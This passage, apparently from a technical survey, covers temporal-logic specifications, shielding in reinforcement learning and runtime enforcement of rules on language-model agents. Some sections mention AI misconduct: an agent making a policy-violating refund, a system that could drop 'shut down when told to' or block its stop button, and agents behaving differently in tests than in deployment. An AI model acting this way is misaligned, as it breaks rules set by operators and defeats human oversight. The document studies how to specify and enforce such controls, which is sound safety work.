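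The most encouraging result comes from *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns*, in which Filipovikj and Seceleanu gave five engineers at the truck manufacturer Scania six requirements for a fuel gauge. The engineers had never used patterns before, but with a short tutorial and a program that offered five patterns, they made the same choice as an expert in 27 of 30 cases. They took 26 minutes on average for all six requirements and spent nearly half of that time on the most complicated one.

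This was a small test under favourable conditions, since the engineers could ask the researcher in the room for help. It also had no comparison group that formalised the same requirements without patterns. Templates can't prevent people from choosing the wrong template. One engineer twice chose "P is followed by S within T" for a requirement that should always hold, and made up a time limit because the template had a blank for one.

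Structured English seems to help less with judging a specification than with writing one. Siu and colleagues showed participants each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. A reader can understand each line of a specification without knowing which runs the lines allow together.

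### Translation by language models

A language model can write the formula instead. In nl2spec, by Cosler and colleagues, the model translates fragments of the sentence as well as the whole. For "every request by agent 2 is eventually granted", it might pair "request by agent 2" with r2 and "eventually granted" with F g2. These pairs make a wrong operator easy to spot if a word in the sentence corresponds to it, and the user can correct a fragment's translation and ask for a new formula. A missing outer G is harder to spot in "a request by agent 2 leads to a grant", because no word there means "always".

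In NL2LTL, a Python package by Fuggitti and Chakraborti, the model selects a template, such as response, and fills in the blanks. The resulting formula is well-formed and has its G in the right place, but the model can still pick the wrong template, and some requirements fit none of them. Dantas and colleagues list NL2LTL among studies with a moderate risk of bias, which have hand-picked benchmarks, few domains and no independent replication.

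A parser can check whether a formula is well-formed, but whether it has the right meaning is harder to grade because correct formulas can look quite different. For example, ¬g2 W r2 and G(g2 → O r2) are equivalent, but a text comparison would mark one of them wrong. A fair test therefore has to check logical equivalence or use human graders.

Language models could already handle simple formulas in 2024. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) first tested a model on formulas from an earlier publication, which it solved without difficulty, and then on 17 harder ones, some of which combined many small formulas. A program used example traces to correct the model's answers and improved 12 of them. After correction, 16 of the 17 expressed the original intent. But the researchers derived the English descriptions from finished formulas, so the descriptions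 were probably clearer than ordinary requirements.

Dantas and colleagues report much lower figures for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which people use to describe a planning problem to a program, including the available actions and the goal. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL were semantically correct. Dantas and colleagues say that translators into LTL also produce mostly well-formed output that often has the wrong meaning, but these percentages are not evidence about LTL, because a PDDL description has many more parts than G(r2 → F g2), and each part can be wrong.

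Signal temporal logic includes numbers and time intervals, which a translator can also get wrong. *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains models to translate into this logic by rewarding them for the steps of a translation. Its benchmark includes special predicates for the moment when a quantity rises above or falls below a threshold. English requirements often don't make clear whether they refer to that moment or to the whole time the quantity stays past the threshold. For example, a requirement might say "an alert must follow within one second whenever the delay is above 80 ms". Suppose the delay goes above 80 ms at second 1 and stays there until second 10. If only the crossing counts, a single alert at second 2 is enough. If every second above 80 ms counts, repeated alerts are needed. Both formulas are well-formed, and only the person who wrote the requirement can say which one is right.

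*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) says that translation by language models still needs careful human supervision. The experiment by Siu and colleagues suggests that asking people to approve the finished formula would be a poor way to supervise it.

### Showing traces to the author

People are better at judging traces than at writing formulas. In all five groups of the finite-trace study, participants had lower error rates when they only had to say whether a trace satisfied a formula (2% to 27%) than when they had to write a formula (21% to 66%). Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess, but the gap is large. An author who checks a trace against their own requirement doesn't need to understand the formula.

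Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, use this in a tool called PICK:

1. A language model proposes several formulas for an English requirement, and the tool can add variants that reflect known misconceptions.
2. The tool takes two candidates and looks for traces that one accepts and the other rejects.
3. The author says whether each trace is acceptable, and the tool uses the answers to eliminate candidates.
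4. If one candidate is left, the tool returns it. If none is left, it reports a problem.

For "agent 2 gets exactly one grant", the tool might show the trace {g2}, {g2}, {}, {}, …. An author who rejects this trace rules out F(g2 ∧ X G ¬g2) without reading the formula.

They tested PICK on people with almost no knowledge of LTL, using the answers from the earlier misconception studies as candidate formulas. With 3 to 9 candidates, people had to classify a median of 8 to 13 traces. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* that PICK worked significantly better than showing people the candidate formulas. It also helped people notice when no candidate was right.

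Asking whether a particular trace is allowed can also clarify a requirement. "Agent 2 gets a grant after each request" leaves open whether a grant in the same step counts, and asking whether {r2, g2}, {}, {}, … is allowed settles it. Often the problem is an unclear requirement rather than the writer's knowledge of logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, 18 of 285 student answers were correct for a different but reasonable reading of the question, for example that a light which "will turn on" must be off at first. After the researchers reworded some of the questions, this happened in 1 of 58 answers from the next group.

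### Equivalence checks

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a systematic procedure for finding a finite trace on which two formulas disagree. It first tries all short traces in order of length. If none of them separates the formulas, it turns each formula into an automaton and combines the two into one that accepts a trace only when exactly one of the formulas holds on it. If the combined automaton accepts no traces, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, any trace it accepts is one on which they disagree.

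Short traces are enough to distinguish G(r2 → F g2) from r2 → F g2. The formulas agree on every trace of length one, but on the two-step trace {}, {r2}, only r2 → F g2 is true.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) applies the same idea to a set of candidate formulas from a language model. It generates two kinds of traces for each candidate: those that only that candidate accepts, and those that the candidate rejects but another accepts. The system's next stage uses these traces as feedback to refine the formulas.

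Comparing candidates this way reveals only mistakes on which they differ. If a language model leaves out the outer G in every attempt, all its formulas may be equivalent, and the check will produce no trace for the author to judge. The variants that PICK adds help here, because a single variant with an outer G would lead the tool to show the author the trace {}, {r2}. The author can also misjudge a trace, and then the tool may eliminate the correct formula.

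Some mistakes can be detected without a second formula for comparison. Two participants in the finite-trace study wrote the equivalent of G(g1 ∧ X ¬g1) to say that a light alternates between on and off. No trace satisfies this, because g1 would have to be both true and false at step 1, and a program that checks satisfiability can report the problem. Such a program is also useful to experts. Greenman and colleagues call G red U ¬red, a common wrong answer in their first study, unsatisfiable, but it is true of every trace on which the red light is off at step 0, since "until" requires nothing of its left side if the right side is true at the start.

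The same check can show that a list of requirements contradicts itself, although *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* says that doing this efficiently for signal temporal logic is an important open problem. A satisfiable formula can still be wrong, and all three mistaken formulas for the arbiter are satisfiable.

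## What happened when AI systems were held to such specifications?

A proof about a system may stop being valid once the system learns, because learning changes its behaviour. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011, first published in 2000), Gordon studied which kinds of learning keep a proof valid. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. Gordon considers this law too general to implement and works with specific rules such as "Never delete a user's file."

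### Changes that keep a proof valid

Gordon's agents follow plans in the form of finite automata, in which each state allows certain actions and each action leads to a next state. In her main example, one rover collects samples on another planet, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. The invariant is that the second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. The response property is that whenever the first rover delivers something, the lander must eventually receive. A model checker confirms that the three plans together satisfy both properties.

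The agents then learn by making small changes to their plans. For each kind of change, Gordon asked whether it could break a property that held before:

| Change to a single plan | Invariants | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action from a state | always survive | always survive |
| Allow a new action in a state | may break | may break |
| Make an action lead back to the same state, or to a state that another action already leads to | always survive | may break |
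| Make an action lead anywhere else | may break | may break |

Removing an action is safe for every temporal property, because it only removes runs. If all the old runs satisfied a formula, so do the ones that are left. This may seem wrong for response properties, since the deleted action could lie between a request and its grant. But then the runs that contained the request and relied on that action disappear too. (The plan may have no runs left at all, and Gordon notes that the learner has to check for this separately.)

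A small arbiter illustrates the third row. In state A it grants access to agent 1 and moves to state B, where it grants access to agent 2 and returns to A. Suppose the arbiter learns to stay in A after granting access to agent 1. It can't do anything it couldn't do before, so it still never grants access to both agents at once, but agent 2 never gets access again.

If each agent has its own plan, even this kind of change can break an invariant. Suppose the lander used to switch from transmitting to receiving when the second rover picked up new samples, but now learns to keep transmitting. The rover still moves to its delivery state and may deliver during a transmission, although its own plan has not changed. With separate plans, removing an action is the only change in the table that is always safe.

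For the other changes, Gordon wrote programs that recheck only what the change could have affected. If a state gets a new action that leads to an existing next state, verifying an invariant only requires checking whether the new action is forbidden. Her quick test for response properties never passes a harmful change, but it rejects some harmless ones.

Gordon timed these programs on randomly generated plans for three agents. With 45 states per agent, fully rechecking a response property took about 48 minutes on average, while the quick test took six millionths of a second. Half of the quick test's verdicts were false alarms, compared with a third for plans with 25 states. Gordon thinks the false alarms matter little, since an agent can try many other changes in the time one full check takes. The experiments measured only the checking, so they don't show whether agents that learn this way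 become better at their tasks.

Her results apply to plans that a program can edit one transition at a time. A neural network has no list of transitions to edit, and a single training step can change its behaviour in many situations at once. Later work therefore mostly leaves the learner alone and checks its actions.

### How to compute a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a separate component, the shield, between the learner and its environment. The shield blocks any action after which a violation might become unavoidable. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner has to save energy without being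 told how energy use depends on the water level.

They compute the shield before training starts:

1. A program translates the specification, which must be a safety property, into a monitor. For the tank, the monitor tracks how long the valve has had its current setting.
2. The designer describes the environment as a second automaton, called the abstraction. It lists how the water level can change under each valve setting. It needs no probabilities and nothing about energy.
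3. The program combines the two into a game. At each step the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the monitor reaches "violated". The game for the tank has 602 states.
4. The program solves the game. It starts with all states in which no violation has occurred and removes every state where some observation would leave the controller without an action that stays in the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. From any state that is left, the controller can avoid a violation forever.
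5. During training and afterwards, the shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these remaining states.

The finished shield enforces two limits that don't appear in the specification. First, it doesn't let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in. Starting from 93 litres, the level reaches at most 99, but starting from 94 it could reach 100. Second, the valve has to stay open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again.

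The arbiter shows the same kind of planning ahead. Suppose a learned arbiter must never make a double grant and must answer each request at the same step or the next. At each step it can grant access to agent 1, to agent 2 or to nobody. Its shield allows the following:

| Situation | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Nobody is asking and no request is left from the previous step | all three |
| Only agent 1 is asking, and no request is left from the previous step | all three |
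| Both agents are asking, and no request is left from the previous step | grant to agent 1, grant to agent 2 |
| A request by agent 2 is left from the previous step | grant to agent 2 |

When both agents request access at once, granting neither request violates no rule at that step. But both requests would then be due at the next step, when the arbiter could grant only one. A monitor that reports violations would detect the problem one step too late.

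A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or it can let the learner choose and replace any unsafe choice. When the shield replaces a choice, the learner can receive either a penalty for the original choice or the reward that the replacement earned. Neither method guarantees that the learner will stop choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every run satisfies the specification as long as the environment does only what the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only when, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything seen so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

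The guarantee ends when the environment does something the abstraction excludes. If the tank leaks 3 litres a second, for example, the game enters a state that counts as a win for the controller, because the controller is only required to cope with the environment described. All actions are allowed from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need to model what is unsafe the main downside of their approach, but they consider it unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the situation.

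### The first shielded learners

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. It was not allowed to hit a wall or a moving opponent, or, in one of the worlds, to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps.
- A simulated car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. It also wasn't allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers.
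- The water tank had the rules described above.

The shields prevented all violations. Without one, the car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also learned faster in the grid worlds, the car task and the tank, but the shield made no difference to the score in Seaquest. Large penalties for unsafe actions were a poor substitute for a shield in the smaller grid world, where an unshielded learner that received them never reached the best score. Computing a shield for the grid worlds, the car or the tank took two seconds or less.

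These were favourable conditions. The grid-world abstractions were exact. In Seaquest, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. Its atomic propositions were therefore always correct, which isn't guaranteed for a robot that relies on cameras and other sensors.

### Repairing a shield when its assumptions fail

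Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tackle the problem of an environment that breaks the designer's assumptions. They write the specification in GR(1), which lists assumptions about the environment separately from the guarantees that the system has to provide. One of their two test cases is a mine with a water pump:

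- Guarantee: G(highwater → X pump), meaning that the pump runs one step after the water is high.
- Guarantee: G(methane → X ¬pump), meaning that the pump is off one step after methane is present, because it could cause an explosion.
- Assumption: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane), meaning that high water and methane never occur together.

If they do occur together, the pump has to be both on and off at the next step. An ordinary shield has no correct action left. The new method handles this in four stages:

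1. A checker compares every step with the assumptions and pauses the agent if one of them fails.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the failed assumption until it fits what has happened.
3. A synthesis tool tests whether a controller can still provide all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the tool returns a strategy with which the environment could defeat any controller. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken a guarantee, and the tool then computes the shield.

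In the mine, the repaired guarantee requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repaired specification is always realizable, is consistent with the run so far, and is never stricter than the old one.

The agents were trained in a mine where the assumption held and tested in one where it sometimes failed. "Success" in this table is the share of test episodes that satisfied the repaired guarantees. Rewards are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

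| System | Average reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both original guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with a shield that repairs itself | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The fixed controller that succeeds follows one strategy and ignores the reward, while the learner with the repairing shield can look for the best strategy among the allowed ones, which explains the difference of about 250 points between them. The learner without a shield earned the highest reward of the five but failed in every episode.

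The 100% refers to the weaker rules, since no controller could have satisfied the original ones. The repair weakened the pumping rule. It could instead have weakened the methane rule, forbidding pumping in methane only when the water is low. That would have been equally valid logically, but it could lead to an explosion. Someone who knows the mine should therefore review a repair before anyone relies on it. Georgescu and colleagues make this easier by producing repairs that a human can read.

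Their shield also partly covers liveness. The specification requires that high water is eventually cleared, which depends on the assumption that two-step periods without methane will keep recurring. The shield blocks actions that would make a liveness goal impossible, but it doesn't force the agent to reach the goal, so the agent could in principle put it off forever.

The other test case was Seaquest again, but below a certain level the oxygen ran out twice as fast as the designer had assumed. Shields computed from the wrong oxygen model failed. With the repairing shield, the submarine had enough oxygen in every test episode and gave up only the divers it could no longer reach safely. Two standard methods train a learner to keep its average rate of violations low, without blocking any actions. Learners trained with these methods also never ran out of oxygen, but only because they were so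 cautious that they scored much lower than the learner with the repairing shield. In the mine, learners trained with the same two methods satisfied the rules during training but in only about 1% of test episodes.

### Learning from the formula itself

We can also make the formula itself the learner's goal, instead of adding a shield to a learner that pursues some other reward. The learner then looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. A designer would like a guarantee that, for example, after a number of steps we can calculate in advance, the learner has, with 95% confidence, a policy whose probability of success is within one percentage point of the best possible.

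In 2021 Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that for most LTL formulas no learning algorithm can offer this in an unknown environment. It is possible only for formulas that can be judged true or false within a fixed number of steps on every run, such as F≤3 g2 and G≤1000(r2 → F≤3 g2). The invariant G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) doesn't qualify, because a run that has had no double grant so far could still have one later. Even bounded response, G(r2 → F≤3 g2), doesn't qualify, because it limits the wait after each request but must hold throughout a run of unlimited length.

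An arbiter choosing between two network channels shows why. One channel causes a double grant with a tiny probability ε at every step, and the other never does. The learner isn't told which is which, but it may experiment for any number of steps n, fixed in advance.

Now let ε be 1/(100n). The learner then has at least a 99% chance of seeing no double grant in its n steps, even if it always uses the bad channel, and a log without one doesn't show which channel is bad. But over an infinite run, the probability of never having a double grant is 1 with the good channel and 0 with the bad one, as it is for any fixed positive risk per step. Switching between the channels forever doesn't help, since the arbiter would still use the bad one infinitely often. So for any n, there is an environment in which n steps are not enough.

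A finite time horizon removes the problem. If the goal is to have no double grant for 1,000 steps, using the bad channel lowers the probability of success by at most 1,000 · ε. To stay within one percentage point of the best policy, the arbiter only has to avoid channels with a risk above 0.00001 per step. About 300,000 steps on a channel without a double grant are enough to rule out such a risk with 95% confidence.

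"Eventually" causes the same difficulty as "never". Suppose one channel delivers agent 2's grant with a probability of one in a billion per step and the other never delivers it. The first satisfies F g2 with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, but a learner will probably see no grant on either for a very long time.

Under the theorem, a learner may still find the right policy eventually, but nobody can calculate in advance how long that will take. A designer with extra knowledge about the environment can avoid this limit. If the designer knows that every possible fault has a probability of at least 0.001 per step, about 3,000 steps without a fault are enough to rule one out with 95% confidence. The abstraction behind a shield is knowledge of this kind, because it specifies which events are possible. A shield can therefore enforce an unbounded "never" from the first step of training,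 although a learner can't acquire the same guarantee from data.

### Agent-C

A language-model agent acts mainly by calling tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Each call is a short piece of structured text with a name and some arguments, so a program can check it before anything happens. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use this in a system called Agent-C. Its rules correspond closely to the specification patterns that are common elsewhere:

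| Form of rule | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Before | before reading a file, the agent has opened the same file | precedence |
| After | after opening a file, the agent closes the same file | response |
| Forall | the agent never deletes the folder "/root" | absence |
| Exists | the agent creates resource 456 at some point | existence |

Unlike the atomic propositions of LTL, these rules can refer to data, such as "the same file", and can query the database that the tools use.

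Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is producing it:

1. It reads the name and the arguments of the proposed call and checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. It looks up any facts that the rules need, for example who placed the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and asks a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can be true together, whether the result complies with the rules.
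4. If it does, the call goes ahead. If it doesn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead.

Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in an open-weight model's text and continue from there, because the model's internal probabilities are accessible. Commercial providers don't reveal all of these probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start, which uses more text.

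An After rule needs separate treatment, because no unfinished session can violate it. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C checks for anything still outstanding, such as an open file. If it finds something, the session ends with an error status. Agent-C doesn't close the file itself, so it may only be able to report violations of After rules.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, each with its own written policy. Under the shop's policy, a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one task, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest commercial models at the time, tried to issue this refund although the rule was in its instructions. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case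 to a human employee.

The comparison included two other guardrails. DynaGuard has a second language model judge the agent's output against the policy. AgentSpec checks actions against formal rules, but its rules can't refer to the data behind the tools. "Conformance" measures compliance with the rules, and "utility" is the share of tasks an agent completes while complying with them.

| Measure | No guardrail | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
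|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance, average of the open-weight models | 37.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Conformance, average of the commercial models | 80.6% | | | 100% |
| Utility, Qwen3-32B (open-weight) in the shop | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Utility, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | | | 75.2% |
| Utility, GPT-5 | 66.1% | | | 70.6% |

The 100% figure follows from Agent-C's design, which blocks every call that breaks a rule, so anything lower would have pointed to a bug. The utility figures are more informative because the design doesn't guarantee that a blocked agent will find another way to do its job. Qwen3-32B completed twice as many tasks with Agent-C as without it. With DynaGuard, it completed fewer than half as many as with no guardrail.

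For the commercial models, utility rose much less than conformance. Sonnet 4.5's conformance rose from 77.4% to 100%, but its utility rose by only 3.4 percentage points. If both measures cover the same tasks, the share of tasks in which the model broke no rule but still failed rose from 5.6% to 24.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 17.6% to 29.4% for GPT-5. Apparently, most of the sessions that used to contain a violation now complied but failed.

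Conformance also means compliance with the formal rules, which can differ from the written policy. The policy lets a customer prove their identity by email address or by name and postcode, but the formal rule that Kamath and colleagues print for looking up an order is stricter and accepts only the email address. Their printed rule for refunds is weaker than the policy. The policy requires an existing card, while the formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so an agent could violate the policy this way and still score 100%.

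Kamath and colleagues describe their approach as enforcing contracts, which in programming languages state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also uses contracts over time to supervise agents.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

Agent-C intervenes when the next call would break a rule, but by then the agent may have no good way forward. ProbGuard, another monitor for language-model agents, tries to intervene earlier by estimating how likely a violation is. It sorts the situations in logs of past runs into a limited number of states and builds a Markov chain from how often each state followed another. While the agent works, ProbGuard identifies the current state, computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from there, and intervenes if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

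Here is an invented example. An agent has to free up disk space and must not delete backups. In the logs, it was in the state "looking for files to delete" 200 times. At the next step it deleted a backup 30 times, deleted only temporary files and finished 120 times, and kept looking 50 times. The probability x that it eventually deletes a backup satisfies

x = 0.15 + 0.25x, so x = 0.2

With a threshold of 10%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent starts looking, before it proposes deleting anything. Four out of five of these interventions interrupt a run that would have ended well. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor does nothing in this state, and one run in five ends with a lost backup unless something else stops it. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse a lost backup is than an unnecessary interruption.

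This prediction is based on what the agent usually does, unlike a shield, which is based on what the environment could do. It needs no hand-written model of the environment, but its accuracy depends on the logs. If the developer replaces the language model or users start asking for different things, the old counts may be wrong. The prediction is also the same for every visit to a state, so an agent that has just read a warning about backups gets the same 20% as one that hasn't, unless the states are defined to separate the two cases.

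### High conformance and few completed tasks

The survey by Dantas and colleagues, which introduced the Safe Success Rate, reports a much less encouraging result from τ-bench. Enforcement blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. Judged by conformance alone, this would look like a success, as would the arbiter that grants nothing.

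Some of this gap is a matter of arithmetic, because the 94% counts actions and the 5% counts tasks. Suppose an agent attempts three unsafe actions in the course of a task. Enforcement catches each of them with probability 0.94, and after a block the agent finds a permitted way to continue in 30% of cases. The probability that it gets through the task safely is

(0.94 · 0.3)³ ≈ 0.02

If the agent recovered from 95% of blocks instead, the result would be about 0.71. The rate of blocked actions is the same in both cases, so it is a very poor guide to how many tasks an agent will complete. What happens after a block matters more. Agent-C has the model try again and notifies it when its attempts have failed, which may be one reason utility rose in Agent-C's tests.

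Some agents would also have failed without enforcement. Qwen3-32B completed only about a quarter of the shop's tasks in compliance with the policy when it had no guardrail. To measure how much enforcement reduces task completion, an evaluation has to run the same model on the same tasks without it and count every task the model completes, including those where it violates the policy. If a model completes 4% of tasks under enforcement and 6% without it, the low figure mainly reflects a weak agent. If it completes 4% under enforcement but 60% without it, most of those successes either depended on breaking rules or were lost because of the blocks.

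The survey's result doesn't contradict Agent-C's, since the two come from different enforcement systems, but it does make it hard to say what a developer should expect from a new system. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence in this field as low. Agent-C's figures also come from its own developers and cover only two kinds of customer service.

A low completion rate isn't always a fault. When a customer demands a refund to the wrong account, the best an agent can do is refuse and hand the case to a person. A benchmark that counts only refunds paid would score this as a failure, and the agent would score higher if it paid the refund.

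## Which safety requirements do these logics fail to capture?

Agent-C's rules can require an agent to close the same file that it opened. LTL can't express this for an unlimited number of files, because its propositions can't refer to data. LTL also can't express some requirements about counting, what remains possible, and comparisons between runs. A requirement like "never cause harm" has a very short formula, but the formula depends on the word "harm", which nobody has defined precisely.

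### Counting

LTL cannot express the rule that agent 2 never gets more grants than it has made requests, because no finite-state monitor can check it. Suppose a monitor with N states could, and consider N + 1 traces with 0 to N requests and no grants. Two of them, with i and j requests (i < j), must leave the monitor in the same state. If j grants then follow each, the trace with j requests obeys the rule and the one with i requests violates it, but the monitor gives both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

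How much this matters depends on what a response is supposed to settle. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga and colleagues, 2025) sorts these requirements into six types by whether requests may pile up, whether one response settles all of them, and whether responses may come unrequested. A waiter who comes to a table answers every earlier wave of the hand, but a vending machine should count each coin separately. All six types satisfy G(req → F resp), but the two in which each response settles only one request need a counter. Under the stricter of these two, a finished log is correct if responses never outnumber requests along the way and the totals are equal at the end.

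Schwer (2007) points out in *Temporal Reasoning without Transitive Tables* that Manna and Pnueli's specification of an arbiter tacitly assumes equal numbers of requests and grants.

Logics and automata with counters exist, but they can quickly become too powerful to analyse. *The logic of temporal domination* (Studer, 2023) gives the example of requiring that an operating system never kill more processes than it has started. An automaton for this has to test whether a counter is zero. With several such counters, it can imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can answer every question about its runs. Designers can often avoid the problem by limiting the count. For example, if the arbiter refuses a ninth open request, the count stays between 0 and 8, and an ordinary monitor can track it.

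### Data

Suppose a shop may send a refund only to the account that paid. For one particular account a, this is easy to write, with O for "at this step or an earlier one":

G(refund_a → O paid_a)

Three accounts need three such formulas. But the shop can't list the accounts of its future customers, and an LTL formula has only finitely many propositions. First-order temporal logic solves this with variables:

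∀x G(refund(x) → O paid(x))

This formula is still too weak, because it lets the shop refund Alice's order to Bob's account if Bob has ever bought anything. The rule has to mention the order o as well:

∀o ∀x G(refund(o, x) → O paid(o, x))

Many security rules have the same structure. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines access control as requiring every operation to be within its requester's rights over the object.

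No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every first-order formula, even without temporal operators. Checking a finished log is much easier because it contains only finitely many orders and accounts. A monitor can store each payment in a table and check every refund against it, although the table may grow without limit. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) mentions several monitor designs that handle data, including register monitors and quantified event automata.

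A programmer can also compare the accounts in ordinary code and set a proposition, "wrong_refund", to true when they differ. The requirement is then the invariant G ¬wrong_refund, and its complexity is in the code that sets the proposition.

### What remains possible

An obvious requirement for an AI system is that an operator can always stop it. Suppose one system can either continue or stop at every step, while a second can only continue. The second system's only run, in which it continues forever, is also a run of the first. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so every LTL formula that is true of the first system is also true of the second. But the first system meets the requirement and the second doesn't, so no LTL formula can express it.

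Computation tree logic (CTL) can express it, because it has the quantifiers A, "on all runs", and E, "on some run":

AG EF stop

CTL can require that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to a stop. But Sogokon and colleagues note that it can't express F G p, which means that p eventually becomes true and stays true.

Gordon's result shows that an agent can drop an action from its plan without breaking any property that held before, provided the property is one that every run must have. The result does not extend to AG EF stop, which may become false if the agent drops the action "shut down when told to".

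AG EF stop requires that a stop always be reachable, but it doesn't specify who can cause it. A system that can always shut itself down but ignores its operator satisfies the formula. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express that the operator has a strategy that leads to a stop whatever the system does.

A log can't show whether either version holds, because it records only what happened, not what else could have happened. Testers can instead press the stop button in many situations and check G(press → F≤2 stop), which is an ordinary bounded-response property. This formula holds vacuously if the system prevents anyone from pressing the button, so testers also have to check that the button can be pressed.

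### Comparisons between runs

Suppose a customer service agent can see whether a customer is on a secret fraud list but must not reveal this in its answers. It answers each refund request with "approved" or "under review". No single conversation can violate the rule, because either answer would be fine if the agent also gave it to other customers.

An agent that answers "under review" exactly when the customer is on the list reveals whether the customer is listed, but an agent that chooses its answer by tossing a coin does not. Every run of the revealing agent is also a possible run of the coin-tossing one, so again no LTL formula can accept the coin-tossing agent and reject the revealing one.

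Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets.

CTL and its extension CTL* don't solve the problem either. As *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) explains, they can quantify over runs, but each part of a formula can refer to only one run at a time. HyperLTL, the subject of *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), gives names to whole runs so that a formula can compare them. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, uses it to state observational determinism, here with "in" for the public input and "out" for the public output:

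∀π ∀π′ ((in_π ↔ in_π′) → G(out_π ↔ out_π′))

If two runs π and π′ start with the same public input, their public outputs must be the same at every step. The formula doesn't constrain the secret, so the secret may differ between the two runs, and the public outputs can't depend on it.

A program can check this formula by running two copies of the model side by side and searching for a pair of runs that violates it. A model with 1,000 states has up to a million pairs of states. Finkbeiner reports that formulas with only "for all runs" take comparatively little computation to check, but each switch between "for all runs" and "there is a run" can increase the computation exponentially.

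Observational determinism is too strict for a language model that samples its words at random, because the same input can produce different answers without any leak. Generalized noninterference allows this variation. For any two runs, it requires a third that combines the secret input of the first with the public input and output of the second. But it is too weak to protect the fraud list. If the agent answers "under review" to 99% of listed customers and 1% of the others, it meets the requirement because customers in both groups can still get that answer or a different one, yet the answer is a strong hint about whether a customer is listed. To rule this out, the specification would have to compare the probability of each answer between the two groups.

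Other requirements on AI systems also involve comparing several runs. For example, to state that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, we have to compare runs that differ only in whether they are tests. Finkbeiner also counts robustness as a hyperproperty, in the engineering sense that a disturbance doesn't push a system far from its expected course.

A limit on the mean wait is an ordinary property if the mean is taken within each run, and a hyperproperty if it is taken over all runs. Suppose each of 100 runs contains one request, and 99 of the waits last half a second while one lasts 20 seconds. The mean over all runs is about 0.7 seconds, so the system meets a one-second limit on that mean. It fails the same limit applied to each run, because one run has a mean wait of 20 seconds.

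### Defining "harm"

The formula G ¬harm is an invariant, so any of these logics can express it. It is short only because it treats "harm" as a basic statement with a known truth value at every step.

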